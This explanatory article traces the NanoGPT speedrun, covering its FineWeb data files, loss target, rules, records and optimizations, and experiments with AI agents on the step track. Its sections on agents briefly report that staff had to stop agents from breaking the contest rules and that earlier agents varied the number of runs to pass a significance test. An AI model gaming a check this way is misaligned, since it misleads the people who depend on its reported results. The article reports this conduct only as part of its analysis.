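# The FineWeb 10B-Token Sample as the Fixed Dataset of NanoGPT Speedruns

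## The FineWeb sample, its GPT-2 tokens and the 3.28 target

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs). The machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan opened its code repository in June 2024. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets the target at a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered English web text. All contestants use the same FineWeb sample of about 10 billion tokens. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had used that sample in May 2024 to train a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. His code takes 45 minutes on eight H100s. By February 2025, contestants had cut that to just under three minutes.

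### Training by next-token prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words stored as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and changes them in steps. In each step, the program runs the model on a batch, which is a set quantity of training text, and compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. It then calculates the direction in which each weight should change to make those tokens more probable. The optimizer is the rule that turns these directions into new weights, determining how far to move each weight and how much to carry over from earlier steps.

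The measure of success is the loss. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.61, and only complete certainty costs nothing. Validation loss is the average over N tokens of text kept out of training:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

A lower score is better. The validation text must stay out of training because a model can memorize text it was trained on, and a good score on memorized text would be weak evidence of how well the model handles new text.

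### From Common Crawl to a 10-billion-token sample

Common Crawl is a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built FineWeb from 96 of these snapshots. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that they chose each processing step by training otherwise identical models on differently processed text and comparing the models' scores on standard tests.

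The FineWeb team first extracted text from the raw web pages, because Common Crawl's text-only files kept too much boilerplate and too many menus. A blocklist then removed adult sites, a language classifier kept only pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, and older quality rules removed repetitive or malformed pages. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

The team then looked for duplicates with a method called MinHash, which reduces all the five-word sequences in a document to 112 short numerical fingerprints, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in any one group. If s is the share of five-word sequences that two documents have in common, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% when s is 0.75 and about 5% when s is 0.5.

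The scope of deduplication mattered more than the method. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working back from the newest. This deleted as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and barely improved the models. To find out why, they took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of the text that had survived and another on text that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text was better; the surviving pages held more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and raised the scores. FineWeb can therefore contain copies of one page from different years, though a sample of roughly one token in 1,500 will seldom include two of them.

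A final round of filters removed, among other things, documents in which hardly any lines end in punctuation or at least two-thirds of lines are shorter than 30 characters. This left 15 trillion tokens, and later snapshots have raised the total to 18.5 trillion.

Few people can train on that much text. In the discussion thread *Sample dataset?*, a user asked for a version of about 10 billion tokens, and in May 2024 Hugging Face added random subsets of 10, 100 and 350 billion tokens. According to the dataset card, Hugging Face drew the smallest subset from the middle one and the middle one from the largest. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, Thomas (2025) counted 14,868,862 documents and 10,336,315,397 GPT-2 tokens in the smallest subset, or about 695 tokens per document. Some of the text is unpolished despite the filtering. The first document, for example, is a forum post about the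 plot of a soap opera and consists mostly of exclamations.

### Why FineWeb-Edu losses do not compare

The speedrun uses plain FineWeb, which is easy to confuse with FineWeb-Edu because Karpathy has used both. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept the pages with a grade of 3 or more, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens. Karpathy's video lecture on reproducing GPT-2 uses FineWeb-Edu, as benzales's file list in *build-nanogpt* shows.

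A model's loss on one dataset is a poor guide to its loss on the other. Thomas trained two models of GPT-2's smallest design, each on about 3.2 billion tokens, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model reached a loss of 3.69 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, while the FineWeb model reached only 3.94 on held-out FineWeb text, presumably because educational prose is more regular and so easier to predict. But on the same FineWeb text, the FineWeb-Edu model did worse than the FineWeb model, with a loss of 4.16. The guide *reproducing gpt2* reports a loss of about 2.85 for a model of the same size on OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's original training data, which isn't comparable with 3.28 either. Comparing losses also requires using the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes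 each piece harder to predict even if the model is just as good.

### The files

The speedrun uses a copy of the sample that Karpathy's code has already converted to GPT-2 tokens, with a special token marking the start of each document. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, numbered from 0 to 50,256. A 16-bit integer can hold any number up to 65,535, so each token takes two bytes and the whole sample takes about 20 gigabytes.

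The code cuts this stream into shards of 100 million tokens, about 200 megabytes each. Every shard starts with a header of 256 four-byte numbers. NVIDIA's *nanogpt dataset* documents the header's contents as an identifying number (20240520), a version and a count of the tokens, which fill the rest of the file. One shard is for validation and the others, a little over a hundred, are for training. The contest scores only the first 10,485,760 tokens (10 × 2²⁰) of the validation shard, about a tenth of the file.

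Anyone could rebuild these files from Hugging Face's original, but one reason not to is the time it takes. The original is a 27.6-gigabyte download that still needs tokenizing, and delays on a rented machine cost money. Thomas puts the rent for one with eight H100s at about $24 an hour. In September 2024, kjj0 (2024) put the finished shards online as *fineweb10B-gpt2*. A fast run uses only a fraction of the sample, so in early 2025 Jordan instructed contestants to download only eight training shards, which hold 800 million tokens in 1.6 gigabytes.

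The other reason is that versions people prepare themselves can differ. When Thomas tokenized the sample, the tokenizer stopped with an error because one web page contained the literal text of GPT-2's end-of-document marker. Thomas set the program to treat it as ordinary text, but someone else might have dropped the page. Later, Thomas needed more training text and could not be sure that the software had shuffled the documents the same way as before. Neither problem did much harm to a hobby project, but in a contest where entrants compete over hundredths of a unit of loss, they would make it unclear whether a gain came from the method or the data. Shared files remove that doubt, and the contest's rules forbid changing the stream of tokens.

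The 10B sample has also been used outside the speedrun. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) combined it with smaller, cleaner datasets and trained on the mixtures with a modified version of the speedrun's code. They left web text out of their validation set because, they argued, its noise can hide differences between training recipes. The speedrun validates on web text despite this noise, averaging the loss across ten million tokens.

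### The llm.c run and where 3.28 comes from

In 2024 Karpathy wrote llm.c, a compact program for training GPT-2. It is written in C and CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming language, and doesn't use the usual large software libraries. On 28 May of that year he published a walkthrough for reproducing the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Willison (2024) reports in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that the run covered 10 billion tokens of FineWeb in 90 minutes on eight A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. That is about 1.9 million tokens per second. Howell's summary of the walkthrough, *Reproduce GPT-2 in llm.c*, gives about 20,000 steps, so each batch held around half a million tokens.

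Jordan's table of records starts with the same recipe, at 45 minutes on eight H100s. The log for that entry is dated October 2024, so it seems to be a later rerun on the newer chips. Jordan also took the 3.28 target from this baseline. The repository links the target to a sentence in which Karpathy expects the run to end at "about 3.29", so the target is within about 0.01 of the baseline's expected result.

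The 3.28 target is harder to reach than the score of OpenAI's own small GPT-2 on this kind of text. Howell reports that Karpathy's model beat OpenAI's on the held-out FineWeb text, without giving the margin. Thomas found that OpenAI's small GPT-2 scored 3.50 on FineWeb text held back from the same sample. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, repeated the measurement with nearly the same result and also tested GPT-2 medium, which is almost three times as large and scored 3.23. The target is therefore between the two scores and closer to the medium model's. Thomas did not use the contest's validation shard, but random samples of millions of tokens from one source should agree closely.

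The model card *gpt2-124m-fineweb* lists a loss of roughly 3.29 for OpenAI's small GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu. This is almost the same as the speedrun's 3.28 target on FineWeb, but the match is a coincidence and can cause confusion.

Karpathy's copy of GPT-2 has a lower loss on FineWeb than OpenAI's original, 3.28 against 3.50, but this does not make it a better model in general. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a private collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so a test on FineWeb favors the copy, which was trained on FineWeb. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, Howell reports nearly equal scores of 29.9% for the copy and 29.4% for the original, where guessing would score 25%. In another test, by Thomas, after further training to follow instructions, OpenAI's small GPT-2 consistently gave better answers than Thomas's own models, including some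 that had reached a lower loss.

### What a loss of 3.28 amounts to

Jordan also states the target as a single probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the correct tokens gives the probability that the model assigns to the whole validation text, and a qualifying model must give the 10,485,760 scored tokens a joint probability of at least

e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760)

The exponent, about −34.4 million, is the negative of the average loss of 3.28 multiplied by the number of tokens. The probability is therefore extremely small, as it would be for any particular text of that length.

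Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, is easier to picture. At the target loss of 3.28, perplexity is about 26.6, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick the next token from 26.6 equally likely candidates. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in the vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.82. OpenAI's small GPT-2, with a loss of 3.50, has a perplexity of about 33.

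Small differences in loss matter more than they seem to, because perplexity is exponential in the loss. A drop of 0.01 cuts perplexity by about 1% at any starting loss, and such drops get harder to achieve as the loss falls. When Thomas doubled the FineWeb-Edu model's training from two days to four on one consumer GPU, its loss on its own validation text fell from 3.69 to 3.66.

Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A loss of 3.28 equals 4.73 bits per token (3.28 divided by ln 2), and arithmetic coding can use the model's predictions to store text in almost exactly that many bits. The scored tokens would take up about 6.2 megabytes, compared with 21 megabytes as 16-bit integers and about 42 as plain text, at the usual four or so characters per token. Decompressing them also requires the model, and the 124 million weights of Karpathy's baseline take up another 248 megabytes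 at two bytes each.

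## How fixed tokens and rules make training runs comparable

One way to compare models that use different tokenizers is to measure loss per byte of text instead of per token. At four bytes of text per token, a loss of 3.28 is about 1.18 bits per byte. A model whose tokens averaged five bytes would compress the text equally well at a loss of 4.10. No such conversion exists for losses on two corpora that differ in predictability.

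The speedrun avoids both problems by fixing the text, the tokens, the target and the hardware. Training time is then the only score:

time = training tokens needed to reach 3.28 ÷ tokens processed per second

Contestants can reduce the number of tokens a run needs by getting the model to learn more from each one, or increase throughput by making the program run faster. Many changes improve one but worsen the other, and the total time shows whether the trade was worth making.

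A method that lowers the final loss saves time only if the contestant then shortens the run. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a typical case, in which three Yale students added a small adjustable gate to the model's attention layers, which draw information from earlier tokens. This lowered the loss enough that they could train for 30 fewer steps and still reach 3.28, cutting the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

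Jordan argues for a shared contest because papers on training methods each use their own benchmarks. In comments hidden in the source of the repository's front page in May 2025, Jordan described a reader who finds that better settings for the older method remove much of the gain such a paper claims. That reader has no obvious place to publish the result. In an open contest, the reader can submit the better settings as an entry.

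### The rules and how they changed

As of October 2025, Jordan listed three rules and allowed everything else. Entrants may not change the streams of training and validation tokens, though they may change the batch size, the architecture and the sequence length, which is how much text the model processes as one piece. Their mean validation loss must be at most 3.28, and they must do enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. They also may not switch on extra compiler options in PyTorch, the speedrun's software library, because those options save a few seconds of training but can make the untimed preparation take more than half an hour.

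The rules of November 2024, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, limited the model to 124 million active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token. They required no statistical test, though Jordan suggested aiming for 3.278 to be safe. One participant in the *Speedrunning ideas discussion* asked whether the cap would allow a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Such a model could have far more than 124 million parameters in total. Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes* shows that by February 2025 the cap had been removed and the p < 0.01 requirement added. Contestants can now add as many parameters as they like if the run still gets faster.

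The rules also let contestants feed the validation text to the model in pieces of any length, because the target is a probability for the whole text. The result must still be a valid probability model, so each prediction may depend only on earlier tokens, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one.

### Working the significance test

Two runs of the same program end at slightly different losses, mainly because they start from different random weights. The test asks how likely the submitted results would be if the program's true average were exactly 3.28. Suppose five runs end at 3.2765, 3.2772, 3.2781, 3.2790 and 3.2797. Their mean is 3.2781 and their standard deviation is 0.0013. A one-sided t-test divides the margin below the target by the uncertainty of the mean:

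t = (3.28 − 3.2781) / (0.0013 / √5) ≈ 3.27

With five runs, t must exceed 3.75 for p to fall below 0.01. Here p is about 0.015, so the submission fails even though all five runs beat the target. Eight runs with the same mean and spread would give a t of about 4.14 and a p of about 0.002, which passes. An entrant who falls short can do more runs or train slightly longer to widen the margin.

By May 2025 Jordan had waived the test for entries that only speed up the program, since the same calculation done faster should reach the same loss. An error soon got through because of the waiver. Tests by the holder of record 24 showed that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, had a mean loss of 3.281, which is above the target. Jordan took the blame for having changed some constants in the model's final layer while re-timing record 21 on newer software. The later entries probably inherited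 the change. The four records stand, because restoring the old constants would probably fix them, and record 26 brought the loss back under the target.

### A faster run that did not count, and a slower one that did

On 20 January 2025, a contestant called alexjc posted a run of 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99 minutes. The run used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with a vocabulary almost half the size of GPT-2's that still covers as many bytes per token. Jordan attributes the speedup to the smaller vocabulary, which removes many weights and much arithmetic from the model's input and output layers, rather than to the model learning more from its data. He lists the run as notable but keeps it out of the record table because the rules don't allow contestants to change the tokens.

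Choosing a tokenizer is part of building a language model, but excluding tokenizer changes means entrants can't benefit from a better choice. To allow other tokenizers, Jordan would have had to restate the target in bits per byte and let entrants prepare their own files, which would have brought back the doubts about data that the shared shards removed.

The timing change after record 21 had the opposite effect, adding seconds to the time of an unchanged method. Until then, the first ten training steps were untimed to let the GPU code warm up. Jordan moved the warm-up to dummy data and started timing every real step, which added 0.85 seconds. A ban on one compiler option added about three more seconds but saved contestants about 25 minutes of preparation. Record 21 went from 2.933 minutes to 2.997, and then to 3.014 when Jordan re-timed it with a newer PyTorch. Record 22's time of 2.990 minutes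 is therefore longer than the original time of the record it beat.

Times compared across this change are off by about 2%. That error is small next to the fall from 45 minutes, but it is larger than the gain in many single records. Software versions also keep changing. Record 25 was only a PyTorch upgrade, and it saved about four seconds.

### Fixed data and scarce data

Speedrun contestants must all draw their training text from the same source, but they can use more of it, and the only drawback is a longer run. By early 2025, a record run used about 0.73 billion tokens, or about 7% of the sample, so it didn't need to repeat any text.

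*NanoGPT Slowrun* reverses these conditions. Contestants get 100 million FineWeb tokens, as many as one shard holds, and the lowest validation loss wins, with no limit on time or computing power. They have to reuse the same text many times, so the main danger is that the model memorizes it. Contestants can use optimizers that would be far too slow for a speedrun, and very large models become practical with strong regularization, which means restrictions that discourage memorizing. A method that wins one contest can easily lose the other, so speedrun results are a poor guide to training when text is scarce.

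### The step track

Jordan's repository also hosts a contest, the step track, in which training time doesn't count. Entrants must reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. The data, batch size and architecture are fixed, and entrants may change only the optimizer, its schedule, the initial weights and a few related settings. Because the batch size is fixed, fewer steps always means fewer tokens. An optimizer can win even if each of its steps takes twice as long, so a step record may not help on the time track.

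*Leaderboard*, a results table for AI agents working on this track, lists Jordan's April 2026 baselines. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, needed 5,625 steps. Muon, which was developed in the speedrun, needed 3,600, or 3,500 with two of its settings raised by a quarter. Further tuning reduced this to 3,325.

Tuning alone thus cut Muon's step count by almost 8%. A new optimizer no better than Muon could have looked 8% better against the first Muon baseline, which is the kind of false gain Jordan complained about. Muon's lead over AdamW is too large to explain this way unless AdamW was very badly tuned.

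By mid-May 2026 the best human entry took fewer than 3,000 steps, and the differences between records had become hard to distinguish from noise. The significance test compares an entry with the target loss of 3.28, not with the previous record. The June 2026 record of 2,925 steps had an estimated 0.168 chance of being no improvement.

### Measuring AI agents

Fixed data and automatic scoring also suit tests of AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the results. Nobody has to judge an agent's idea, because the training run produces a score.

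*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent receives the training script of one record and tries to match the next. It may also get a hint in one of three formats, from pseudocode to a paper-like description. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers. Record 8, for example, cut the time from 12.0 minutes to 10.8, so an agent that reached 11.4 would have recovered half. The agents tested struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints.

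Within a year, agents were setting new records. Wang (2026) reported in June that Recursive, a company that applies AI to AI research, had cut the time-track record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran two larger experiments on the step track, where the hardware doesn't affect the score. Both used H200 GPUs, which are newer than the H100. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first, a two-week experiment that ended in mid-May. It used two agents, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Together they made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU hours. The best public record at the start was 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. By the end, people had reached 2,990 steps, Claude 2,930 and Codex 2,950.

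The agents had a lot of human help. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules. Both agents could also read other contestants' entries. Claude's best recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a human contestant's variant of Muon, which Claude found only after a restart by staff. In a separate trial, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The experiment is good evidence that agents could combine and tune published methods, but much weaker evidence that they could invent new ones.

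In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested agents without internet access, in 153 runs across 18 models. Each run had eight H200s. The agents started from a tuned baseline that the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps but that passed Prime Intellect's own check only at 3,290. The human record was by then 2,600, in an entry still awaiting review. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the full results, including these:

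| Model | Best step count | Share of gap to human record closed | Step count after 24 hours | Days run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 1.1 |

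The 24-hour column is the fairer comparison, since Prime Intellect usually started several runs per model and continued the most promising. Fable 5 still leads there, but by much less. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps, against 2,950 in May. It had about a day this time instead of two weeks, so the lack of internet access can't account for the whole difference. But other people's entries had clearly helped it a lot in May.

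None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones were more careful with noise. They repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, while weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. In 42 runs, the agent discovered that the loss varies slightly even when the random starting point is identical, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. The loss varies much more between starting points, so an agent can detect a smaller gain by testing two recipes from the same start.

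### What the p-value does not protect against

Prime Intellect accepted a result only if the mean validation loss of exactly eight runs, from starting points the agent couldn't choose, was below 3.27859 (3.28 − 0.004/√8). It put the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand. It fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had abused the freedom to vary it to pass the test. An agent that keeps adding runs and stops as soon as p falls below 0.01 has a chance of passing by luck well above 1%.

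Trying many recipes has a similar effect. Out of 1,000 recipes with a true mean of exactly 3.28, about ten would pass at p < 0.01, and the public would see only those ten. Rerunning the passing recipes from new starting points would identify most of those that had passed by luck.

Every run is scored on the same validation text, so reruns can't detect whether a method suits that text in particular. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, counts nearly 100 records since May 2024. All of them had to reach the target on the same tokens, which amount to only about 15,000 documents of average length. The models don't train on these tokens, but people and agents keep only the changes that lower the loss on them. Over thousands of experiments, some of the settings they keep may work slightly better on these documents than on other web text.

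Overfitting to the fixed documents is unlikely to explain the large gains. A change that halves the training time would have to fit those documents remarkably well to be useless on other data. The risk is greater for late records that adjust several settings at once and save less than 1% of the time.

Jordan concedes that the charge of "overfitting to val loss" is hard to refute, but offers one result in reply. Jordan scaled the speedrun code of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the resulting model matched the GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag. Training cost $233, against $576 for Karpathy's version. HellaSwag is a different kind of test, so the early gains were not limited to the validation text, but most of the records came later and are not covered by this result.

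An easy and more direct check would be to compare older and newer records on the roughly 90 million tokens in the validation shard that go unscored, since these play no part in choosing records. If contestants have been overfitting, the newer records' advantage should shrink on that text.

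## Which changes cut the record from 45 minutes to 68 seconds

By September 2026 the time-track record was 67.6 seconds, 40 times faster than the baseline. Training time is tokens divided by throughput, so two early records with known token counts show where the first part of that gain came from.

| Run | Training tokens | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm.c baseline | 10 billion | 45 min | 3.7 million |
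| 8 November 2024 | 1.7 billion | 7.8 min | 3.6 million |
| January 2025 | 0.73 billion | 3.0 min | 4.1 million |

The November figures come from Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, an archived copy of the repository's front page, and the January figures come from Jordan. Between the baseline and January 2025, training time fell by a factor of 15 and the number of training tokens by a factor of 13.7, so throughput rose by a factor of only about 1.1. Most of the speedup came from reaching the target loss of 3.28 with fewer tokens.

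Throughput, though, also depends on how much work the program does for each token. Three of the 2024 records came mainly from making the program faster, with a combined speedup of about 1.33 times. Throughput in November was still no higher than the baseline's, so other changes must have reduced it by about a quarter.

Training time can be split further into tokens × operations per token ÷ operations per second. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) used AI models to estimate the first two terms from the record logs. By early 2026 the record was about 30 times faster than the baseline, and nearly all of that speedup came from doing less arithmetic. Operations per second contributed a factor of only about 1.1, which is a rough estimate and, again, a net one. In Brunborg's list of records, the speedups from entries since May 2025 that describe only faster software or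 smaller number formats multiply to roughly 1.3.

The token split is hard to calculate for 2026, because recent runs change their batch size partway through and their entries list steps rather than tokens. In January, ClassicLarry (2026, *New Record*) cut the number of steps from 1,765 to 1,600 by adding a table of token pairs. Steps fell 9% but time fell only 5%, so the average step became about 4% slower.

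### The main records

| Date | Record | Main changes since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | llm.c baseline |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | Muon improvements, ReLU², QK-norm, zero initialization |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 min | Muon's work shared between GPUs, PyTorch 2.5 |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 min | Separate input and output tables, skip connections |
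| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention |
| 17 December 2024 | 3.57 min | Value embeddings, sliding windows |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 min | 8-bit output layer, long and short windows |
| 24 October 2025 | 2.35 min | About 20 small changes |
| 20 January 2026 | 99.3 s | More small changes, table of token pairs |
| March 2026 | about 86 s | Mostly faster GPU code |
| September 2026 | 76.3 s | Denser connections between layers |
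| September 2026 | 67.6 s | 8-bit arithmetic in more layers, smaller attention vectors |

Brunborg's list goes from 79.2 seconds to 76.3 seconds, with no entry for the 77.34 seconds that Wang reported for Recursive's agents in June 2026.

### Muon

The baseline's optimizer, AdamW, scales the update of each weight separately, according to the recent size of that weight's gradient (the direction and rate at which the loss changes with it). Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. In simplified form, one step is:

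M ← μM + G

W ← W − η × orthogonalize(M)

Here W is the weight matrix, G its gradient, M a running sum of gradients, μ the share of the old sum that carries over, and η the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Any matrix M can be written as U S Vᵀ, where U and V hold directions and the diagonal matrix S holds the strength of each direction, called its singular value. In a typical gradient, a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly moves the weights along those few. Orthogonalizing M replaces it with U Vᵀ, which sets every strength to one, so the weaker directions get as large an update as the strong ones.

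Computing U and V exactly would be too slow. Jordan adopted a suggestion by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse to approximate the result with a Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. The program divides M by its overall size to get X, then repeats this five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each step of the iteration keeps the directions the same and changes each strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Over five steps, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and then 0.71, while a strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70. Jordan chose the coefficients to enlarge small values as quickly as possible. The strengths never settle at exactly one, but Jordan found that this hardly matters if they end up between about 0.7 and 1.1.

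*Muon optimizer* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Muon had already cut the time in a similar contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and improvements a week later brought it to 22.3. According to Jordan, Adam, a close relative of AdamW, needs about 1.5 times as much training text as Muon.

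Jordan also says that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time, but it added more at first. On 18 October 2024, splitting Muon's calculations between the GPUs cut the record from 15.2 minutes to 13.1. If all eight GPUs had been repeating the same work and then each did an eighth of it, Muon's overhead fell from 2.4 minutes to 0.3, which is about 2% of the new time.

### Architecture

GPT-2 consists of 12 blocks. Each has an attention layer and an MLP, which processes each token on its own. The largest proportional cut before autumn 2026, from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, came from four changes made together on 14 October 2024:

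- ReLU² replaced the function inside the MLP. It sets negative numbers to zero and squares positive ones.
- QK-norm rescaled the vectors that attention compares, so that no comparison can produce an extreme score.
- Zero initialization made each block start by adding nothing to its input, so the model begins as a very simple function and brings its blocks in gradually.
- Padding the vocabulary from 50,257 to 50,304 entries, a multiple of 128, gave the GPUs matrices of a size they handle efficiently.

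The entry doesn't say how much each one contributed.

In November, contestants gave the model separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them, whereas GPT-2 uses one table for both. This took the record from 12.0 minutes to 10.8. The next entry cut it to 8.2 minutes, partly by adding skip connections, which carry information from early in the model directly to later layers. It also capped the scores that the model converts into probabilities, replacing each score z with 30 × tanh(z/30). Lowering the cap from 30 to 15 in January 2025 saved another 5%.

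Value embeddings, added in December 2024, are extra tables with a learned vector for each token. The model mixes these vectors into its attention layers. The tables add many parameters but little arithmetic, since the model only looks up one row per token.

Skip connections were still producing gains in 2026. TMTPost's *彩云科技*, a Chinese news item of 8 September 2026, reports that the company Caiyun set two records with architectures it had presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 and 2025. One, MUDD, lets each layer combine the outputs of earlier layers in proportions that vary from token to token. The two entries cut the record time by 3.1% and 3.7%, which were large gains by then.

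### Cheaper computation

Attention compares each token with earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the sequence. Until November 2024, the speedrun used sequences of 1,024 tokens. These often cut a document in two or joined unrelated pages, since the average FineWeb document has about 695 tokens. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that skips unwanted comparisons, let contestants use sequences of about 64,000 tokens, and the record fell from 7.2 minutes to 5.03.

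Comparing every pair of tokens in a piece that long would take an average of 32,000 comparisons per token. A sliding window avoids this by comparing each token only with the most recent stretch of text. Contestants then started with a small window and widened it during training, which saved another 7%. Later, they gave most layers a short window and a few a long one. In autumn 2025, the short windows started at 128 tokens and the long ones at 384.

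These changes probably helped the model learn as well as saving computation. Between 8 November and mid-January, the number of training tokens fell by a factor of 2.3, while throughput rose only by a factor of 1.1.

Contestants also saved time by storing numbers less precisely. An 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one, and an H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the program has to scale its numbers carefully to fit. Contestants began in January 2025 with the output layer, which does nearly a third of the multiplications in a model with the smallest GPT-2's design. By 2026 they had extended 8-bit arithmetic to parts of the MLP and attention layers. One entry that did this, and also shortened the vectors attention compares from 128 numbers to 96, cut the record by 8.1%, from 73.8 seconds to 67.8, the largest gain since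 January 2025.

Contestants also wrote their own kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. A GPU often spends more time moving numbers to and from memory than calculating with them. A fused kernel does several operations in one pass, so the intermediate results never go back to memory. Fusing the first half of the MLP with its ReLU² function saved 2.1%. Muon repeatedly computes XXᵀ, which is symmetric, so another kernel calculates half of the matrix and copies the rest. This saved about a second, according to the 2025 post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

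Some records came from upgrading PyTorch, without any new idea from the contestants. The upgrade from version 2.4.1 to 2.5.0 in October 2024 cut the time by 8%, from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. Later upgrades saved 2.4% in July 2025 and 1.1% in early 2026. Some of the improvement between the first and last records is therefore the work of PyTorch's developers.

### The plateau of 2025 and the small gains after it

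The record time fell tenfold between June 2024 and January 2025, then stopped falling. Jordan's table has no new entry from 26 January to 24 May 2025, and the next four records came only from software improvements. It was reasonable to think that few improvements were left.

From July to October 2025, the record fell by about another 20%. Nine of the 17 new entries were by ClassicLarry, a hobbyist who did not work in AI. Many of the ideas were modest. One mixes about 7% of the previous token's vector into each token's, replacing work that the attention layers were doing with more computation. Another saved 1.5 seconds by setting the number of certain adjustable constants to 64. The program ran slower with 56 or 72, and no one fully understood why.

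Brunborg lists 70 records, starting in May 2025 and ending at 67.6 seconds. Together they made training 2.7 times faster, an average of 1.4% each, and only two saved more than 5%. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* counts 36 contributors to the 77 records up to March 2026.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in July that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. At that rate, the 70 records would have cost about $250,000, though the earlier ones were probably cheaper.

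The speed of the early gains is also a little misleading, because the baseline follows a recipe from 2019. Contestants could start by adding improvements others had published since, such as rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its vectors. Gundlach therefore spreads the 30-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which works out to a gain of about 1.6 times per year.

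### Changes fitted to FineWeb

A few records depend directly on the dataset. The attention software needs an upper limit on the number of documents in a batch, and in 2026 contestants lowered that limit to match FineWeb. This saved 0.6%. The new limit would be too low for a collection of chat messages.

Since September 2025 the program has also used at most the first 2,048 tokens of each document. Most FineWeb pages are shorter than that, but in a dataset of books the same limit would exclude nearly all of the text.

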